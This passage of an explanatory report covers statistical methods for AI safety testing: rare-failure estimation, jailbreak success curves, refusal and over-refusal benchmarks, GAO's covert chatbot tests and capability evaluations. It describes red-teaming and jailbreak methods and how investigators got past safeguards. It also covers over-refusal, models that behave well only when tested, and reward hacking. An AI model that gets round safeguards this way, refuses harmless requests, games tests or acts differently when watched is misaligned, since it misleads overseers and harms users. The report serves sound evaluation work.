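Importance sampling worked best, but it has to find at least one input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate the probability from the model's activations alone. One of their methods splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every example of one part with every example of the other. In principle, 65,000 runs then give about four billion artificial examples. The estimates were worse than those from importance sampling. Even so, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, remains more interested in methods of this kind. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces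 a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

These results fall far short of a safety test. A single forbidden token is easy to filter, and real prompts aren't made of independently drawn tokens. Wu and Hilton also corrected the estimates before scoring the methods, using a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which someone testing a real model would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by sampling adaptively among activations. It also warns that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability.

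Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999%), applied importance sampling to more realistic prompts. They used school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. They found that failures cluster heavily. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from versions in which one area was 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

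Their procedure, the cross-entropy method, starts by filling every blank at random. It then makes the values that appear in the failures more likely, and repeats this ten times. Finally, it mixes in some of the original distribution, so that no failure can receive an enormous weight, and computes the weighted estimate. For the same precision, the method needed a median of about 4.6 times fewer problems than plain sampling across the 17 combinations of model and problem in the main comparison. In the best case, which was exceptional, it needed 156 times fewer.

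The saving also depends on how Kim and colleagues define a failure. They have the model answer each problem several times and count a failure only if the majority answer is wrong, which removes chance errors. The 156-fold saving required 16 answers per problem, and with four there was almost no saving. A safety tester usually cares about any single harmful answer, so the failures would be less concentrated and the method less efficient. Most of the lowest failure rates Kim and colleagues measured were around 0.01%, which is closer to four nines than five.

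Their approach would nevertheless suit the red team with nine billion prompts, since each prompt consists of a request and three modifications that a program can choose with known probabilities. If most failures involve two or three of the 397 modifications, the program will soon choose those modifications more often. But it adjusts each choice separately, so it would have more trouble with a failure that occurs only when three particular modifications appear together.

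### A chain of more common events

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that estimates exceedance probabilities using only the tested model's answers. It first constructs a reference distribution over prompts. A program draws 200 numbers from a bell curve and converts them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small separate model, where each token is represented as a list of numbers. The program then replaces each point with the nearest token, and the 40 tokens form the prompt. Every possible prompt therefore has a definite probability, and a small change in the 200 numbers usually makes a small change in the prompt.

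The program then reaches rare behavior in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts and score the severity of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe answers. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold, which about 10% of prompts reach.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts to produce 900 new ones, and reject any change that takes the score below the threshold. An acceptance rule keeps the numbers consistent with the original bell curve.
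4. Keep the top 100 of the new set, raise the threshold, and repeat until at least a tenth of the set reaches the severity of interest.

The estimated probability of the severe behavior is the product of the shares of prompts that pass each stage. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the severe behavior was an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. In the first set of prompts, the longest tenth of answers had at least 492 tokens. Among prompts whose answers reached that length, the longest tenth had at least 1,022 tokens, and among those, the longest tenth had at least 2,243. In the last set, 23.3% of answers reached 6,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 0.0002. This method used 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with the same number would be expected to produce less than one such answer.

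The abstract's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only to common behavior. RARETRAP begins with 200 random prompts and stops there if at least 20 of them show the event, in which case it has only done plain sampling. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on open models. The others took between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts. The researchers compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four setups and found that the two agreed, but they didn't check its accuracy for much rarer events.

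So far, RARETRAP has measured only very long and very repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are not dangerous in the way weapons advice is. Length is also unusually convenient to measure, because an answer of 2,000 tokens is clearly closer to the target than one of 500. If a model's answers are all plain refusals, a harm grader gives them all the same score, and the program cannot use those scores to find prompts that are closer to producing a harmful answer.

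The result also depends heavily on the constructed distribution. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.545 when the program built prompts from the model's own embeddings, and 0.0093 when it used those of a small Qwen model. Both figures may be correct, since they describe different sets of prompts. The paper therefore warns that its probabilities are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". They are mainly useful for comparing models on the same prompts. When the prompts were built from the small Qwen model's embeddings, the probability ranged from about 0.001 to 1 across ten open models.

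### Counting the kinds of failure not yet seen

The methods so far need a behavior defined in advance, but testers also worry about kinds of failure nobody has thought of. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes how Alan Turing and I. J. Good faced a similar problem while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and worked out how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

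The missing mass is the total probability of all the types not yet seen. Its Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. If a red team makes 2,000 attempts and 12 of the failure types it finds occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attempt shows a new type of failure is 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

This works because the attempts are independent draws from one distribution, so the next attempt is about as likely to show a new type of failure as one picked at random from the 2,000 is to show a type missing from the other 1,999. Twelve of the 2,000 attempts showed a type that no other attempt showed, so that chance is about 12 in 2,000. The reasoning holds even though most attempts show no failure. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes the version used here, which counts only "interesting" types in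 the numerator and every attempt in the denominator.

The precision of the estimate depends on what the tester assumes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With 2,000 attempts and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 11 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.6% is almost worthless as a guarantee. The typical error is much smaller. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error for *n* attempts is at most about 0.62/*n*, even for the least favorable distribution. For 2,000 attempts, that gives a typical error of at most about 1.8 points. The error is smaller still when failures are rare. A count of 12 typically varies by three or four, which changes the estimate by about 0.2 points.

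Software testers already use the estimate in fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) treats each path that an input can take through the program's code as a species, and the fuzzer as an ecologist who catches animals at random. In one example, a fuzzer tested a library that decodes images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had not caused any crashes. An input that crashes the program for the first time counts as a new species, so the probability of a first crash can't be higher than the probability of a new species.

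A tester of a language model could do the same by sorting all outputs into types, including harmless ones. The estimate would then be informative even if no output had failed. If the tester counts only failures and finds none, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, and the 3/*n* bound better reflects the remaining uncertainty.

Ecologists also estimate how many species exist in total. The Chao1 estimate adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of species already found, where *f*₁ is the number of species seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, so the estimated total was about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate of the number of missing paths was about three times too high.

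Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly asks models to name mathematical theorems and uses a smoothed version of Good–Turing to estimate how many more they know. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses safety testing directly and gives an upper bound on the probability of an unseen failure that remains valid however often the tester recomputes it. With an ordinary 95% bound, a tester who recomputes it after every attempt and stops as soon as it looks low enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. In the paper's experiments, the new bound held throughout the test at least as often as its confidence level requires.

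The estimate depends largely on what the tester counts as a new type of failure. The missing mass looks large if every wording of a harmful answer is its own type, because nearly every failure is then new, but it soon looks like zero if the only types are "chemical" and "biological". *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* uses an automatic rule that compares a description of each failure with earlier descriptions and counts the failure as new if none is similar enough. This at least makes the decision repeatable. The missing mass measures only how likely the unseen failures are, not how severe, and they could be trivial or catastrophic.

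### Certificates for a stated distribution

A statistical certificate requires the fewest assumptions. The tester specifies a distribution over prompts, samples prompts from it independently, grades the outputs and calculates a confidence interval for the failure rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* mentions two examples. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) gives such guarantees for bias, and *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang et al., 2026) gives them for risks in conversations.

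The usual calculation is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose 10 of 1,000 random prompts produce a failure. The upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which 10 or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which 10 or more would. The interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. It doesn't matter how the model works, whether the failures cluster or what shape the tail has. Kim and colleagues used the same calculation for problems on which a model never failed in a million draws, and obtained an upper limit of 0.00053% with 99% confidence. (They resampled stored answers instead of generating a million new ones, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

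How informative a certificate is depends on the distribution of prompts the tester samples from. Suppose a model gives harmful answers only to harmful requests in one rare language, and does so every time. If such requests make up 1% of the distribution, the certified failure rate will be around 1%. If they make up 0.001%, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly show no failures, and the tester can certify a rate below 0.3%. Both certificates are valid, so readers should check the distribution before they interpret the rate.

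The certified rate is an average. To get closer to the worst case, a tester can measure each sampled prompt's elicitation probability and certify the share of prompts for which it exceeds a threshold, such as 10%. If none of 3,000 sampled prompts exceeds 10%, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 does. This takes many more attempts, because the tester must try each prompt many times.

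### When the attacker adapts

All of these methods assume that future prompts will come from the distribution that the tester sampled. This is often a reasonable approximation for ordinary users, but an attacker changes the prompts that fail, tries again, and then uses whatever works as often as possible.

If a model has a failure rate *r* on the tester's distribution, and no prompt becomes more than *R* times as common in later use, the new failure rate is at most *R* × *r*. For example, if *r* is 0.03% and changes in users' habits make some prompts up to ten times as common, the rate can't exceed 0.3%. But if an attacker finds one working prompt among nine billion equally likely ones and sends nothing else, *R* is nine billion, and the bound is far above 100%, so it doesn't limit the failure rate.

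Three pieces of evidence suggest that adaptation changes results in practice. The first comes from fuzzing. The fuzzer in *STADS* also adapts, building new inputs from ones that worked. After ten minutes it had covered 70.5% of the program's code. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%, a jump that *STADS* attributes to adaptive sampling. Most of the other forecasts in that example were accurate to within a percentage point, so nothing in the method's results indicated that this one would be wrong.

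*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studied an attacking model that learned from its results. By the twelfth round, its prompts for a given behavior were 37% to 39% less diverse, and its success rate was higher than at the start. It also used more hypothetical framings. Prompts from the first round would therefore have been a poor sample of those in the twelfth. The size of the change is less certain because the three runs ended when they met a criterion for lost diversity, and part of the loss came from changes in prompt length.

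Adaptation can also change the shape of a trend. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the attack success rate grows slowly with the number of attempts, as a polynomial, when the attacker adds nothing to the request, but exponentially when the attacker injects specially crafted text. A tester who fitted a curve to attempts without injected text would greatly underestimate the success rate with it, however many attempts the fit used.

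Anthropic's forecasts have the same limitation. The researchers simulated attackers who don't adapt, and they list changes in the prompt distribution as future work.

One proposed remedy is to give every input an attacker could send some probability, however small, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Wu and Hilton suggest this for detecting a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested. But if a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and all prompts of 40 tokens are equally likely, each prompt has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸⁸. To rule out a single bad prompt, the tester would have to distinguish that probability from zero, and Wu and Hilton's experiments only went down to 10⁻⁹. They add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict, or the model's responses to random inputs would meet it by accident.

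### What a tester can still claim

For ordinary use, a forecast or certificate remains meaningful if the tester sampled recent traffic and keeps checking that new traffic looks similar. Anthropic's researchers suggest continuing the measurement after release, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning signal and refitting the trend as new prompts arrive. This catches gradual changes in how people use a model, but a sudden, successful attack may do damage before the next update.

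High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones when the attacker adapts. The attacker can always draw prompts from the tester's distribution, so a well-informed attacker could do at least as well as random prompts with the same number of attempts. If the forecast is that one of 100,000 random prompts will work half the time, the developer has good reason to fix the model before release. A forecast that the most effective of them will work one time in a million gives the developer some information about ordinary users but very little about attackers.

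A tester can also treat each whole attack as a single trial. Attempts within one attack depend on each other, but separate attacks by the same program are independent if each starts afresh. Suppose a tester runs an adaptive attack program 200 times, with a limit of 1,000 attempts per run, and no run succeeds. The probability that another such run succeeds is then below 1.5%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds for an adaptive attacker because the adaptation takes place inside each run. The test requires 200,000 attempts, and the bound applies only to that program, that limit and that version of the model. It does not cover an attacker who has a better program or notes from an earlier success.

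## Testing refusal

A refusal test measures how often attackers can get a model to help with harmful requests. An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a single attack success rate applies only to a particular number of attempts. A tester can report more by plotting the share of requests the model has helped with after one attempt, ten attempts, 1,000 attempts and so on.

### How success grows with attempts

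As before, *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p* all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The share of goals that the attacker has still not reached is the average of this over all the goals:

*F*(*k*) = average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The attack success rate is 1 − *F*(*k*). For any one goal, the chance of failure falls exponentially with *k*, but the average over many goals often falls more slowly, as a power of *k*. Earlier experiments had found this pattern for jailbreaks and mathematics problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attributed it to how *p* varies between goals.

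The calculation is short if *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to *p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1). Multiplying by (1 − *p*)ᵏ only adds *k* to the last exponent, so the average is a ratio of two known constants:

*F*(*k*) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *k*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *k*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large *k*, Γ(β + *k*)/Γ(α + β + *k*) is close to *k*^(−α), and therefore

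*F*(*k*) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × *k*^(−α).

Model A has a 1% chance of complying with each harmful prompt, while Model B always complies with 1% of them and never with the rest. Model C's elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 49.5. Their average is also 1%, but about one goal in ten has a probability below 1 in 6,000.

| Attempts per goal | Model A: goals not reached | Model B: goals not reached | Model C: goals not reached |
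|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% | 22% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 99% | 7% |

At large budgets, making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of Model C's remaining goals by a factor of about three (the square root of ten). Early attempts achieve the easy goals, so after *k* attempts most remaining goals have *p* below about 1/*k*. In a beta distribution, the share of goals with *p* that small is proportional to *k*^(−α).

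The result also holds for distributions other than the beta. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the failure rate follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. (They state this for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost equal to *F*(*k*) when *F*(*k*) is small.) They checked the explanation against jailbreak data on 159 prompts from HarmBench. The failure rate on each prompt fell exponentially, while the average across prompts followed a power law for versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. Llama 3 8B's average fell faster than any power law because the attack had worked on every prompt within the attempts allowed, so no very resistant prompts slowed the average down.

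By the same reasoning, a better attack can change the shape of the curve. If the attack raises every goal's probability to at least *p*₀, the share of goals not reached is at most (1 − *p*₀)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with *k*. This would produce the change that Halder and colleagues found when attackers injected crafted text.

A tester can use the distribution of *p* to forecast the success rate with more attempts. With *n* attempts per goal, probabilities below 1/*n* are too small to measure individually, but the tester can count the goals that had no successful attempts and fit a distribution that puts that share of goals near zero. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the success rates. However, the fit can't distinguish a goal with a probability of one in a billion from one that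 the attack can never reach. If 20% of goals are out of reach, the success rate will level off at 80%, even if the fitted power law predicts that it will keep rising.

The budget axis should be logarithmic, with a separate curve for each kind of attack. The error bars should reflect the number of goals. If 22% of 159 goals remain, the standard error is about three percentage points, no matter how many attempts the tester makes at each goal.

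### What the public measures count

Public measures of refusal mostly report one point on such a curve, and they use different units. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a company that also runs red-teaming competitions, gives the chance that a model breaks within one attempt. The attempts are single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical or biological weapons. In the November 2026 reports, the scores for chemical and biological misuse were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

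These figures rank the models by how often a single attempt succeeds, but persistent attackers could do much better. If GPT-6.2 Astra is like Model A, 50 attempts with a 1.4% chance each would succeed at least once about half the time. If it is like Model B, repeating a failed attack would never work.

Some developers publish attack success rates at several attempt counts in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. These rates help distinguish the two cases. If 5% of attacks succeed on the first attempt, the rate after ten attempts should be about 40% for a model like A and still 5% for one like B. But results from only a few attempts can hide large differences. Models A and C differ by less than one percentage point after ten attempts and by about 22 points after 1,000.

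In Gray Swan's competitions, an attempt is one message from a human attacker. Between 16 and 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 people succeeded, averaging about 133 breaks each, so the rate depends heavily on who takes part. Among the 24 models ranked, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. If each model had received an equal share of the messages, a rate of 0.3% would still mean more than 600 breaks.

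FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures what it costs to find an attack that works reliably. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful goals in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They built attacks from 67 known techniques, which allow more than 100 million combinations. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Testing proceeded in three stages:

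1. Try each attack on eight goals per domain, and keep it for the domains where it succeeds on at least four.
2. Try the survivors on 24 other goals in the domain, and keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. Run the remaining attacks on all 72 goals in the domain and apply the 75% threshold.

The first stage saves a lot of money and discards few effective attacks, since an attack with a 75% success rate passes it about 97% of the time. The results are from July 2026.

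| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The statement also describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain, which overstates the result. $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal for biology.

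The dollar cost is useful because an attacker who pays once to find a universal jailbreak can apply it to new requests or pass it on, as with the prompts that always work on Model B. But the 75% threshold excludes attacks that are almost as useful. If two jailbreaks each work on 60% of goals independently, together they would work on 84%, though neither would meet the threshold.

The costs also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software and chooses combinations at random. Expertise makes a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%.

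For the two models for which no universal attack was found, the 3/*n* bound puts the share of random attacks that are universal below about 3 in 1,000. Up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could therefore still be universal. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models.

Grader errors probably make all the counts too low. In a check against 600 human labels, the automated graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. At that miss rate, a universal jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. The real miss rate for such attacks is probably lower, because much of the sample was chosen to have equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. The graders also didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

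The effort needed to jailbreak a model can also be measured in expert working time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The time also depends on the request, and Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Expert time reflects the attacker's ability to adapt, unlike FAR.AI's costs or the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. However, it is harder to reproduce, because another team may be faster or slower.

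### Harmless requests that a model refuses

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero at every budget. A refusal test therefore needs to measure over-refusal too, using harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

The two are hard to separate in cybersecurity. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, give the example of a port scanner, a program that finds open entry points in a network. It can help security staff close those entry points or help criminals get in through them. The authors write for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing and ran 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts on six models in September 2026. The worst, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts. The closed models all stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Those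 figures alone can't show whether the best two had learned to recognize attackers or refused most questions about hacking.

Scale's graders score the request before they read the answer, and then score how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm. They count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. The testers also write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This shows where the model starts refusing, which a set of unrelated harmful and harmless prompts would not show.

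Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, giving more weight to refusals. Four of its five evaluations are public, and the fifth tests whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

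A single score is convenient for choosing a model, but the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 97%. In a weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals, the second model scores higher, 92.3 to 89.3. With four fifths of the weight on refusals, the first scores higher, 93.2 to 91.4. Readers who know both rates can apply their own weights.

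Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, which may add safety filters, and runs open-weight models locally without them. This is realistic, since an attacker can leave the filters off an open-weight model, but it means that differences in results between open and closed models may partly reflect the filters rather than the models themselves.

The difference between Models A and B also applies to over-refusal. If a model refuses each harmless request 2% of the time at random, a user who asks again will almost always get an answer, because the probability of two refusals in a row is 0.04%. If the model always refuses the same 2% of requests, asking again doesn't help, and the refusals may fall mainly on one group, such as nurses or security researchers. So a tester should report the share of harmless requests that the model still refuses after several attempts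 and rewordings, next to the curve for harmful requests. Both must be measured on the same configuration. Otherwise a developer could report attack success with a strict filter and over-refusal with a lenient one, and the combined results would be better than users would get from either configuration.

### Prompts that a model passes half the time

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that testers should focus on prompts that a model passes about half the time. Passing means refusing a harmful request or, in tests of over-refusal, answering a harmless one. A prompt that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails does little to show where the model's limit lies. The information from one attempt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the chance of passing. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 99%, so the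 easier prompt needs about 25 times as many attempts for the same precision.

They object to fixed benchmarks because every model gets the same questions, so strong models bunch together near the top. They cite scores of 91.3% for Claude Opus and 90.4% for Qwen Plus on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but a gap of over 20% between the same models on the harder SuperGPQA. They object to worst-case attacks because searching for failures produces prompts tailored to one target, which are hard to place on a scale shared with other models.

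Their alternative, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for comparing people who take different tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty β, and assumes that

Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty passes half the time. An advantage of one logit, the unit for both ability and difficulty, raises this to 73%, and an advantage of three logits raises it to 95%. The difference between two models' log-odds of passing is assumed to be the same for every prompt, so models can share a scale even if they answer different prompts.

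The method builds a separate scale for each of four categories: refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal, following instructions with constraints, and resistance to flattering the user. The refusal scale uses 875 harmful requests and 397 ways to modify them, as in the example of the red team with nine billion prompts.

1. Combine requests and modifications at random, and run each resulting prompt 40 times on each of nine reference models. These are open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families.
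2. Keep a prompt only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 293 prompts for refusal and 299 for over-refusal.
3. Find the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable, with the average ability set to zero. Then freeze the difficulties.
4. Test a new model on one prompt at a time, each time choosing the prompt that should be most informative given the current estimate of its ability.
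5. If the new model falls outside the range of the reference models, search for new prompts that it passes about half the time. Run these on the reference models to find their difficulty, and estimate the new model's ability again.

With 40 attempts, a pass rate near one half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Having that many attempts also makes it easier to tell whether a surprising result is due to chance or to a prompt that doesn't fit the Rasch model.

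The search in step 5 gives each prompt a reward of 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the model's pass rate. The reward is 1 when the model passes half the time and 0 when it always passes or always fails. The search returns more often to requests and modifications that received high rewards. It tends to add modifications when prompts are too easy and to use fewer when they are too hard.

Wang and colleagues tested the scale by leaving out one reference model at a time. The difficulty ranking of the prompts hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, and the omitted model's estimated ability moved by at most 0.082 logits. The search also found harder prompts for stronger models, as it should, but on refusal it worked poorly where the fit was weakest. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the search chose prompts with an average predicted pass rate of 83%.

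They then placed five models from other families on the scales. The table gives the estimates from the full set of frozen prompts. Zero is the average of the reference models.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 3.60 | −2.20 |
| phi-4 | 2.19 | −0.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 | −1.18 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.30 | −0.54 |
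| Range of the reference models | −0.76 to 1.05 | −1.27 to 0.81 |

Falcon would look like the safest model in a test that used only harmful requests. According to the formula, it would refuse a harmful prompt 97% of the time if an average reference model would refuse that prompt half the time. But it would answer a harmless prompt only 10% of the time if the reference model would answer that prompt half the time. Olmo is much closer to what most users would want.

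These estimates are less precise than they appear. The adaptive test in step 4 put Falcon's refusal ability at 4.91, and the full set put it at 3.60. After the search added 47 usable prompts, the estimate was 3.28 or 3.12, depending on which of the older prompts it included. The stated standard errors for the last two figures are 0.03 and 0.05, so they leave out a good deal of the uncertainty.

Three of the five models were above the reference range for refusal, although none has more than 14 billion parameters. Today's strongest models would probably be further above it. This makes step 5 essential but less reliable. The best reference model would pass a prompt at Falcon's level only about four times in 40, so the difficulty of such prompts is estimated from very few passes. A panel of stronger models would make these estimates more reliable.

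### The case for the worst case

An attacker would choose a prompt that always works over one that works half the time. The boundary search gives a prompt that always works a reward of zero and discards it, even though it would be a safety tester's most important finding.

The Rasch model also represents a single weakness poorly. Suppose a language model refuses nearly everything but always complies with requests in one unusual encoding. If one prompt in 293 uses that encoding, that prompt will barely change the model's estimated ability, but attackers who learn of the encoding will use it every time.

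Worst-case tests can also compare models. Timm and colleagues gave every model the same 1,500 attacks, without tailoring them to any one model, and found large differences. Recording only whether a model has a vulnerability soon stops being informative, because the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Testers can still distinguish models by the time or money needed to find a vulnerability, such as ten minutes for one model and seven hours for another.

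Boundary prompts are therefore good for detecting small improvements between versions or checking whether a safety change has increased over-refusal. To decide whether a model's safeguards are strong enough for release, a developer needs a curve showing how often the best available attacks succeed at each attack budget. In Wang and colleagues' favor, a developer whose search found only the worst prompts would learn little about how the model treats users who send other prompts.

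### What four successful attacks establish

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, states that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two gave information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted content and account suspensions, but the investigators got around these with common techniques. They used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was viable.

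Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised based on the answers. They planned to stop when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

One success is enough to prove that a behavior is reachable. GAO's tests show that the safeguards in place that spring could not be relied on to stop a persistent person without specialist tools. They also show how much the choice of attack matters, since testing only the prepared prompts would have revealed no failures on four platforms.

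Four successes in four tests are also some evidence of how often such an effort works. If the tests were independent and their average chance of success was below 47%, all four would succeed less than 5% of the time. The evidence about any single platform is much weaker, because one test can succeed even when the chance of success is quite low. GAO assigned the scenarios at random and did not publish which platform was which, so nobody can use the results to rank the four companies or to learn how a platform would have handled the other scenario.

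The tests also don't show how often ordinary users receive such help or how today's models would respond. They don't measure how much the chatbots added to what the investigators could have found without them. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO describes no comparison group working with a search engine.

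The failure rate also depends on whether one counts responses or conversations. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found that three fell short of its current policy. That is only 0.9% of responses, but GAO obtained information it judged viable for an attack from the conversation. To measure a range of behavior, GAO would have to run each scenario on each platform many times and record how long each success took. Running both scenarios ten times on all four platforms would require 80 tests, which could take up to 1,920 working hours under the same stopping rule. The results would give a rough curve of success against time for each platform.

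## Testing dangerous capabilities

When a model complies with an attacker's request, how much it helps depends on its abilities. Capability tests measure these abilities with tasks such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol or breaking into a practice computer. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a new model needs and whether to release it.

A model that breaks into the practice computer clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the tester may have worded the task badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and a better-equipped user may get more out of it than the tester did. The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation nonprofit METR describes searching its test runs for reward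 hacks, in which a model earns a passing score without doing the task as intended, and having several people review them before it publishes a result.

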